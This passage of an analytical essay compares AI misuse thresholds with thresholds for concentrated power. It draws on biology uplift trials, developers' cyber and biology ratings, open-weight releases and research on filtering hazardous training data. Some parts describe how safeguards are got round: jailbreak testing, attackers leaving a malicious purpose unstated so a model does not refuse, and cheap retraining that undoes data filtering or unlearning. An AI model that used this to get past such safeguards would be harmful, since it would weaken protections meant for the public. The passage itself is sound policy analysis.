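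The best biology experiment on this question supports the objection. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus, randomly assigning them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

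If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages represent four people with AI and five without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected even a large benefit. If ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as without it, chance could still have explained the difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects and no evidence about the models of late 2026. The models had already done well on written biology tests, but as with coding, high scores did not lead to equal success at the work.

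Developers have restricted models without waiting for better evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons. OpenAI took precautions over Astra in August 2026 for the same reason. Both companies acted because their tests no longer showed that the model was safe, and neither had to show that it would cause an attack.

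Misuse thresholds do depend on judgement as well as measurement, as the objection says. But testers can still come closer to observing an attack than a shift in power, because a working software exploit is already part of an attack, while nothing a model can produce in an afternoon is part of a monopoly in the same sense. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it measured how often the model could turn known software flaws into working exploits. On one set of flaws the rate was 42.4%, up from 30.3% for the previous model. OpenAI feared that Astra might have learned old flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months.

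Biologists can also test the next step on a small scale by bringing novices into a laboratory and seeing what they manage to do. Economists can run similar trials with one worker or one firm, but they can't run one in which half of the world's governments get a new model and the other half don't.

### Whether the same caution could apply to power

A rule for power could use the same wording as the existing misuse rule. If a developer can't rule out that a model would give its holder a decisive advantage, it must act as if the model would. But nobody knows what evidence would rule that out. A developer can often clear a model for misuse by showing that it is weaker than one already judged safe, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the same comparison helps with power only if the models' holders have similar resources and rivals. A strict version of the rule might therefore apply to every leading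 model, while a lenient version that required proof of an advantage would probably take effect too late to do much about it.

It is also clearer how to be cautious about misuse. A company that isn't sure whether a model could help terrorists can keep the weights private, and terrorists will have less help. But keeping the weights private could make the problem worse if the concern is that the model would give the company itself too much power.

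A more practical rule would start with the developer itself, the one user it can study before release. For a month, the developer could give half of its research teams an unreleased model and the other half the best published model. Comparing what the teams achieved would show how much more the private model helped with AI research than what outsiders could already download. METR has proposed several measures that could help, such as asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking researchers about their own speed, and taking AI tools away from some people for a month.

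Such a trial would have many of the problems of METR's own. Researchers would resent having the worse model, the teams would share ideas, and a month is short if gains take nine months to appear. It would also slow half of the company's research, which a company in a race would be reluctant to accept. And it would not measure what the model could do for an army or a bank. But even a rough experiment would distinguish a gain of 5% from a gain of 100%.

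A company that found a large gain could be required to report it to a regulator, let outside investigators check it, or limit its own use of the model until they had done so, instead of having to withhold or publish the model. A false alarm would then do less harm than under a misuse threshold, because the company would lose some time and secrecy, whereas wrongly withholding a model would deprive everyone else of it.

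## Which line has been crossed first

Judging by developers' announcements, AI models have reached misuse thresholds before any threshold connected with power. No developer appears to have announced that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, but since May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have applied stricter rules to models because of biological, chemical or cyber risks. The two companies would probably have kept the weights of those models private anyway. The counterweight argument depends on whether companies that do publish weights stopped doing so when their models reached the same levels, and mostly they didn't.

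### Misuse thresholds up to December 2026

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for weapons | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | OpenAI judged that the model had reached it |
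| September 2026 | Anthropic | CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons), but not CB-2 (novel ones) | Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and judged that CB-2 was not |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cyber | OpenAI gave it the same rating as GPT-6 Astra |

"Precaution" means that the developer could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The first three dates therefore show when developers could no longer rule this out through testing, which may be well before the models became dangerous. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, mid-2025 AI models did not make most participants competent virologists, so the two biology dates from 2025 could be too early.

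In December 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology but not in cyber, though it expected models to reach High in cyber soon. Less than two months later, it began treating a model as High in cyber, and about seven months after that it rated one Critical.

### Whether anyone has a decisive advantage

Developers have reported no comparable steps in the capabilities that confer power. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. By August 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks under supervision, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of progress. In other office work, AI has increased individual output more than company profits. The effects of persuasive chatbots fade within months.

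None of this amounts to a decisive advantage, and competition at the top is close. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that on the coding test DeepSWE, Alibaba measured 75.7 for its own Qwen4-Max, 75.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody has independently verified those scores. A separate ranking in ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) puts Alibaba fifth, behind Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. A company with a decisive advantage would not have four rivals this close or need to cut its prices, as Alibaba has just done.

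Cyber offence is the most likely exception, since GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened test network in every attempt, which OpenAI's previous model had always failed to do. A state that had used such a model to break into its rivals' networks would keep the break-ins secret, so public evidence can't rule out a large lead in spying. Such a lead would still be far from one that all the state's rivals together couldn't counter.

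The order also depends on how much proof each threshold requires. METR's range for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress includes a doubling, so Anthropic could not rule one out on this evidence. If it had been as cautious about automated research as it was about weapons, it would have acted in August 2026 as if its models had reached the research threshold. That would have been 15 months after its first weapons safeguards, six months after OpenAI's High rating in cyber and one month before the Critical rating. Misuse still comes first on this count, but the margin depends on which misuse threshold one picks.

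Even then, the research threshold would show only Anthropic's own speed, not its lead over OpenAI or Google.

### Open models that passed the same levels

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, is the best-documented case of an open model reaching levels at which American developers had already added safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026. By December 2025, OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5 models with safeguards for High biological capability, and by February 2026 it was adding safeguards for cyber capability as well.

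The match is only rough, because CAISI's overall score doesn't come from tests of weapons work and Opus 4.6 is not the model OpenAI rated High. In biology, CAISI recorded whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, has more direct evidence. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

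GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no such purpose stated, and an attacker can leave the purpose out.

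Other open models may have passed OpenAI's biology level earlier. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, it didn't mention safety tests in the documentation, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek placed V3.2 slightly behind the top American models. If it was the usual three or four months behind, it matched closed models from August or September 2025, after OpenAI had started treating its models as High in biology. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and it could well be right, since OpenAI's rating was a precaution.

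Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. In its tests, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public, had completed it in three of ten attempts in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks, but Moonshot still published the weights.

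Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 on average, close to Opus 4.6's 16, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Moonshot had probably published a model above the level at which OpenAI first added cyber safeguards, but below the level at which Anthropic had withheld a model.

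Z.ai was more careful with its next model. On 14 August, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems during its review. Then it published the weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would speed up the threat from attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the danger may be smaller than the alarm implies, but it bases this on Kimi K3's failure to achieve code execution. GLM-5.3 is a later model, and Z.ai thought it dangerous enough to delay.

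These cases received unusual scrutiny. The research company SemiAnalysis found in October that China's leading developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 released models, or about 31, as Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports. The developers may have tested others without publishing the results, and many of the models may have been too weak to need much testing. But for most releases, outsiders can't tell whether the developer knew which levels its model had reached.

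According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. It is harder to say how much the model helped, since some of the hackers might have succeeded without it.

American misuse thresholds have not stopped anyone else from publishing weights. By December 2026, open models had passed several of the levels in the table, and at least one developer near the frontier was still publishing weights.

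### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba narrowed its publication of model weights on 16 November 2026, when it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing them. Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes the decision as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, though Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max private in 2025. Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models with open weights.

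Alibaba does not appear to have said why it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. It emphasized safety at the launch, having removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills and added protections against help with weapons. But Kiến Thức reports that Alibaba's internal tests found no evidence that the model would greatly help users with dangerous tasks. If Alibaba believes these results, they gave it little reason to withhold the weights. Moonshot also reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but still published the model.

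A proposed export ban is another possible reason. Ding and Anderson report that in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that the draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Alibaba does sell Qwen4-Max to foreign users through its Singapore and Virginia services. But it may still have preferred to wait before publishing the weights, because it could switch off foreign access if the draft became law but could not take back the weights.

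A commercial motive for withholding the weights fits the known facts best. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* points out that the company can keep its flagship closed while its smaller models maintain its position in open AI. If the flagship's weights were public, any cloud company could host the model and undercut Alibaba's price of $4.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Alibaba also has large costs to cover, since it aims to build data centres with 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

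A company that stops publishing its models to protect its revenue affects the balance of power as much as one that stops because it fears attacks, since outsiders fall equally far behind. Outsiders lost little in this case because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and scored 67.2 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Qwen4-Max scored 48.5. They would lose much more if Moonshot made the same choice, and no misuse threshold would have played a part.

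### If misuse concerns end publication first

Suppose the remaining publishers decide in early 2027 that their next models are too dangerous to release. At that point the leaders are only about three to seven months ahead, and few people notice any change in the balance of power. The leaders go on improving and selling their models. If the lag starts at four months and time horizons double every four months, the leader's horizon grows from 2 times that of the best published model to 16 times after one year and 128 times after two.

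Some developers that publish weights now talk as if they will soon have to decide whether to withhold them. According to Ding and Anderson, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". DeepSeek's new policy allows it to keep models private on safety grounds.

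But a developer can respond to danger by delaying publication instead of ending it, which lengthens the lag by a fixed amount. Z.ai's delay added two weeks. At the same doubling time, this is a one-time increase of about 9% in the ratio between the leader's time horizon and the published model's. If every publisher held every model back for six months, the ratio would rise from 2 to about 5.7 and then stay there.

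A few months' delay helps defenders much more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, so a biology threshold is more likely to stop publication permanently. But models reached the biology thresholds first, and several companies have so far ignored them.

Governments could also use caution about misuse to gain an advantage. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described in July how Beijing might react to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In one scenario, the developer publishes the weights as usual. In another, ministries get access first, then trusted companies, and consumers only later and in a limited form. In the darkest, the model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and the public hears only rumours. GLM-5.3's release was closest to the first scenario. If China's government kept a later model secret, it would prevent some attacks but also gain an ability that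 its citizens and most other states lacked.

If open releases stopped, a small business could still benefit from the existing models for years, but a rival laboratory would find them out of date much sooner.

### If power comes first

Developers have kept publishing models past several American misuse thresholds, so they may also keep publishing until a lead begins to confer power. In that case, the people who need a counterweight will have one. Suppose that holding the best model began to confer power in August 2026, when Anthropic's progress may have been close to doubling in speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was 64 days behind on a general index, so it matched closed models from about 1 September. Outsiders would then already have a model that matches closed models from after the lead began to confer power, even if nobody published another.

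This is the best case for open weights, and it relies on a measure that favors them. Open-weight models trail further on some cyber measures. A private model that Anthropic or OpenAI was using in August could also have been well ahead of anything on sale on 1 September.

A company can also gain a lead before anyone tests a model for release. It gives a new model to its own researchers, who use it to build the next one, and only later considers whether to offer the first to customers. If the company uses every model privately for eight months before selling it, and open models take four more months to catch up, users of open models are always a year behind. Rules about publishing weights can't prevent this, because the company gains its advantage by using the model before it decides whether to publish it. A finding that the model could be misused can lengthen the private period, unless the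 company also restricts its own use, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

Such a lead would be hard for a company to finance. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a company that kept its best models to itself would need to fund ever larger data centres while its competitors sold better products. It could sell weaker versions, but its rivals would be trying the same thing. It would have to stay ahead of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all at once, or agree with them to hold back. A state that already has a large budget and doesn't need customers faces a much smaller obstacle.

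### If one ability drives both

If a single general ability made models both dangerous and useful, a model that was good at hacking would also be good at AI research, and models might cross the two kinds of threshold together. Scores CAISI published in July allow a small test of this. The table shows each model's percentage score on two hacking tests, a private test of software engineering, and two science tests.

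| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

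Across these four models, scores on hacking and software engineering rise together. PortBench scores have a correlation of about 0.90 with ExploitBench and 0.97 with the hacking puzzles, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The two hacking tests correlate less with each other, at 0.78. Four models are far too few for exact figures, and some of the agreement arises because developers improve many abilities at once with each new model. Still, nothing here suggests that a developer could easily make its models better at software engineering without also making them better at hacking.

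CAISI also combines its tests into one overall scale and one cyber scale. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American models on the overall scale and about four months behind on the cyber scale. If a single ability determined performance on both scales, the two lags would be equal. They differ by about two months, which is fairly small.

Other results show how uneven a model's abilities can be. Qwen4-Max slightly beat Opus 5.5 on one coding test, DeepSWE, but lost to it by 11 points on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 32% against 24% in the later assessment, yet it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. thezvi called Kimi K3's performance "jagged" and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, even though a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put it exactly on the Chinese trend. General ability therefore roughly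 predicts how good a model will be at hacking, but not whether it can take the particular step an attacker needs.

CAISI's scores also provide little evidence about ability in laboratory biology, persuasion or running a company. The case for a common ability is strongest for cyber offence and AI research, because both consist mostly of writing and testing code.

Even with a perfect correlation, the thresholds would be crossed at different times, because developers have set them at different levels. On the most cautious reading, the research threshold was crossed 15 months after Anthropic's first weapons safeguards. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 to 15 points a year, or about 18 points over those 15 months. If all developers had stopped releasing models at the level of those first safeguards, the best public model would score about 18 points below the models that may have doubled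 Anthropic's speed. If they had stopped at OpenAI's High level in cyber, the gap would be about seven points. Only the Critical level in cyber was reached at about the same time as the possible doubling.

Publishers have released models that pass the lower misuse thresholds, and much depends on which threshold they will not cross. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If he is right, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would then have to decide whether to publish models at a level that OpenAI rates Critical.

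## Removing hazardous abilities while keeping general ability

A developer whose model reaches Astra's level in cyber, or a similar level in biology, could remove the dangerous ability and publish the model without it, rather than publishing the model intact or withholding it. Crossing a misuse threshold would then not have to prevent publication, and outsiders would still get a model that is good at research and office work. This works only if the ability is completely gone, does not return when outsiders retrain the model, and removing it does little damage to the model's other abilities.

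Training a finished model to refuse hazardous requests fails because the knowledge stays in the weights. "Unlearning", which alters a finished model to damage what it has learned about a topic, has done little better, since researchers can usually reverse it with a few hundred steps of further training. Several groups have therefore tried to stop models from learning hazardous material.

### Filtering the training data

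The best-known attempt comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set out to build language models that lack the biological knowledge most relevant to weapons. To keep the work safe, they used fairly harmless facts from the same fields as a stand-in. They filtered the training data in four steps:

1. A language model extracted keywords from 24,453 documents on the topic. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the project, puts the final list at about 6,000 terms.
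2. A program searched more than 400 million training documents and flagged those containing at least two of the terms. About 92% passed.
3. The team discarded every flagged document. For the last stage of training it also tried a milder version, in which a small AI model read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.
4. The team trained new models from scratch on what was left, using the same total amount of text as for an unfiltered model.

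Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did better when they could see all the options together, possibly because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The team found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

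These were weak models, however. The team stopped training once the models got half of the original biology questions right, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would make a frontier model any worse at research.

The filter withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, over ten times as much as earlier methods had. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. But 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100.

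O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is obtaining the text. The harmless collection they used and its tests cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering is a fair barrier to a novice but a poor one to a state laboratory.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. A further technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

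O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may not need a model to read it. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on fifty papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts search the web better than novices, so a model that knows a field might also be better at finding information about it. If so, filtering would still help against a user whose model has a search tool, but apparently nobody has tested this in large models. O'Brien has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution and expects it to work less well as models become more capable.

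### Whether filtering works in larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a language model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The 2026 studies used smaller models, but they compared several sizes, which gives some idea of how the results change with model size.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only individual words and phrases. With word-level filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect was larger in larger models. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other subjects did not.

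Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data improved about 36% as much as those trained on unfiltered data at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

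Filtering becomes "more effective with scale" in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly, so a large enough one might still cross a misuse threshold.

Retraining restored the lost ability in the largest protein model for less than $80. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost a thousand times as much, or less than $80,000. That would stop most amateurs but not a government. The assumption is shaky, though, because the retraining needed, as a share of the original training, grew with size in the protein models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's.

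Developers may be able to make it harder to restore a removed ability by retraining. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If dangerous text is scarce, the need for more of it matters more than the extra computing.

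Results from a company's own models are weaker than those from the small studies. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the models' lead over random guessing by a third, while preserving their useful abilities.

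### What filtering could allow in biology

Most of a model's economic value does not depend on virology. A law firm or a software company would hardly notice if a model lost that knowledge, but a vaccine developer might. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Maiwald et al., 2026) suggests a way to reduce this loss by confining the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can cut that part out. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to trusted laboratories, which would depend on the developer's approval for access.

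Filtering training data suits Anthropic's biology threshold for known weapons better than its threshold for novel weapons. The first concerns novices, who may be unable to find the missing text or retrain a large model. The second concerns expert teams, who could restore what the filter removed. They would also care more about the model's ability to reason about new problems, which filtering old facts may barely affect.

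A developer should therefore test a filtered model after trying to teach it the removed knowledge. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss came close to this, because the company had already filtered the training data. The model card says OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But without an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, outsiders can't tell how much the filter contributed to the reassuring result.

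There is fairly good evidence that developers can remove biological facts from small models without much loss of general ability. The evidence that the facts stay removed is much weaker, and there is almost no public evidence on either point for models near the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as a research priority.

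### Why cyber is harder

Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name but never checks the name's length. A programmer reviewing the code and an attacker both have to notice the missing check and work out what happens when someone types 200 characters. Their work differs only after that, when the programmer adds the check and the attacker looks for a way to exploit the error.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because models learn them from a small share of documents. But a model can learn to find faults in code from ordinary programming data, including public bug fixes, and improve by practising on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Removing all of that data and practice would make the model much worse at programming.

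Tests of hazardous cyber knowledge can include ordinary skills. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) classified 20 of 128 questions from one such test as not concerning dangerous knowledge. One of the 20 was about which command compresses files, and a model that failed every question would be of little use to a system administrator.

The later steps of an attack may be easier to separate from general ability. Kimi K3 was strong in general but never achieved arbitrary code execution on the browser tasks that AISI and CAISI gave it. The Decoder links this result to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, Fable's safeguards against offensive requests could explain the gap. Its outputs would have contained few working attacks, so Kimi K3 could have learned general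 skills from them without learning much about the last steps of an attack.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Two Chinese companies have tried removing offensive ability from very large models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, saying it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, despite the word "absolute", because it rises whenever someone else's model gets better at hacking.

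The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber material from the text it used midway through training and from its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the resulting model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

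The model therefore failed twice as often but kept about nine tenths of its successes. The true loss could be larger on hard tasks, because a version that scores 90.5% is too near the top of the scale for the test to measure its full ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, which Moonshot had launched in July. On this test, the removal reduced the model's cyber ability by less than Moonshot had added in about three months.

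Kimi K3.1 Pro's high scores on general tests show that it remained a strong model, but measuring how much ordinary coding ability it lost would require also testing the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot has.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. The model has 770 billion parameters, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company limited cyber training to defence and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Defenders also use reverse engineering to see what malicious software does, and they hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Hy4 might therefore be less useful to a company in Hugging Face's position, trying to understand an attack with an open model.

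Tencent's own testers found no significant concerns about Hy4 helping with cyberattacks in the areas they examined, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*. Tencent also said Hy4 has substantial knowledge of biology but is more limited than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. Without a score for an unfiltered Hy4, it's unclear how much these results are due to filtering and how much to the model's limits. Tencent planned to publish the weights within days of the launch.

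As of early December, nobody appears to have published an independent test of what either model lost. AISI and CAISI's joint assessment covered Kimi K3, not its successor. It is also unclear how long the reductions would survive retraining, and Infobae relays doubts about this from the South China Morning Post. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

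The case that cyber ability is hard to separate from general ability therefore rests on how programming works, the fact that hacking and software engineering scores rise together, and one comparison by a company with an interest in the result. These are reasons to doubt that filtering could keep an Astra-level open model below OpenAI's Critical threshold, but they don't rule it out. Filtering might delay open models from reaching that threshold by a few months, giving defenders some time to fix their software.

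### Automated research and persuasion

Separating the ability to automate AI research from general ability looks harder still. An AI researcher writes code, plans experiments, reads results and decides what to try next, and the same skills make a model valuable in engineering, finance and most of science. A developer could filter machine learning papers out of the training data, but users could give the model those papers to read.

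The people such a filter would need to stop are also the best equipped to undo it. A company that wants to automate AI research on a scale that affects the balance of power already has chips, training data and staff who know how to retrain models. It could undo the filter in an afternoon, even if the same filter would stop a biology student.

No published experiment seems to have tried to remove research ability while keeping other abilities, so this conclusion rests on argument alone. The closest statement from a developer is about dual-use abilities in general. Anthropic warns that some might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, including filtering and its own experimental alternative, GRAM.

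Persuasion has a similar problem. In the experiments with debaters, persuaders changed more minds when they made more factual claims, and a developer can't remove a model's ability to state facts quickly without ruining it as an assistant.

Research ability is hard to remove, which is an advantage under the counterweight argument. A small country's laboratory that downloads a filtered model gives up some virology knowledge and perhaps some hacking skill, but keeps most of what it needs to do its own research. If developers found a way to remove research ability, the published model would be safe to share but of little use to anyone trying to keep up with the leaders.

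## Cryptography export controls in the 1990s and controls on model weights today

A government can forbid a developer to send a model's weights abroad, whether or not the developer can remove the model's dangerous abilities. The United States briefly had such a rule in 2025, and China proposed similar rules in October 2026. The closest precedent is the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, most of which were gone by 2000. Officials defended these controls by citing criminals and terrorists, but the controls also protected the government's ability to read foreign communications.

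### How the United States controlled encryption

At the start of the 1990s, American law classed encryption products as munitions, and a company needed a State Department licence to export them. From 1992, the government approved mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. A computer that can try every 40-bit key in an hour would need seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard at the time. Trying every 128-bit key would take it far longer than the age of the universe.

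Because of US export controls, Netscape made a version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for export. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

Americans could use any encryption they liked inside the United States. The Clinton administration tried to steer the domestic market toward the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that it announced in April 1993. The chip used a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access by forging a piece of data protected by a 16-bit checksum,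 which took about 65,000 tries. Few people outside the government bought phones with the chip.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

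President Clinton's order of 15 November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls. The department's interim rule of 30 December (Federal Register, 1996) linked the move to a plan for managing keys worldwide. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing key recovery, in which a third party holds keys that investigators can demand.

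Critics saw this as a new version of Clipper. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would create a global surveillance system without privacy safeguards. It added that international communications would stay vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers still had to obey the export rules.

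Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had meanwhile sued the government because it required a licence before he could publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government changed its rules before they heard it.

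Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. People could post freely available source code online without a review if they sent the government the web address or a copy.

### Stated reasons and protected interests

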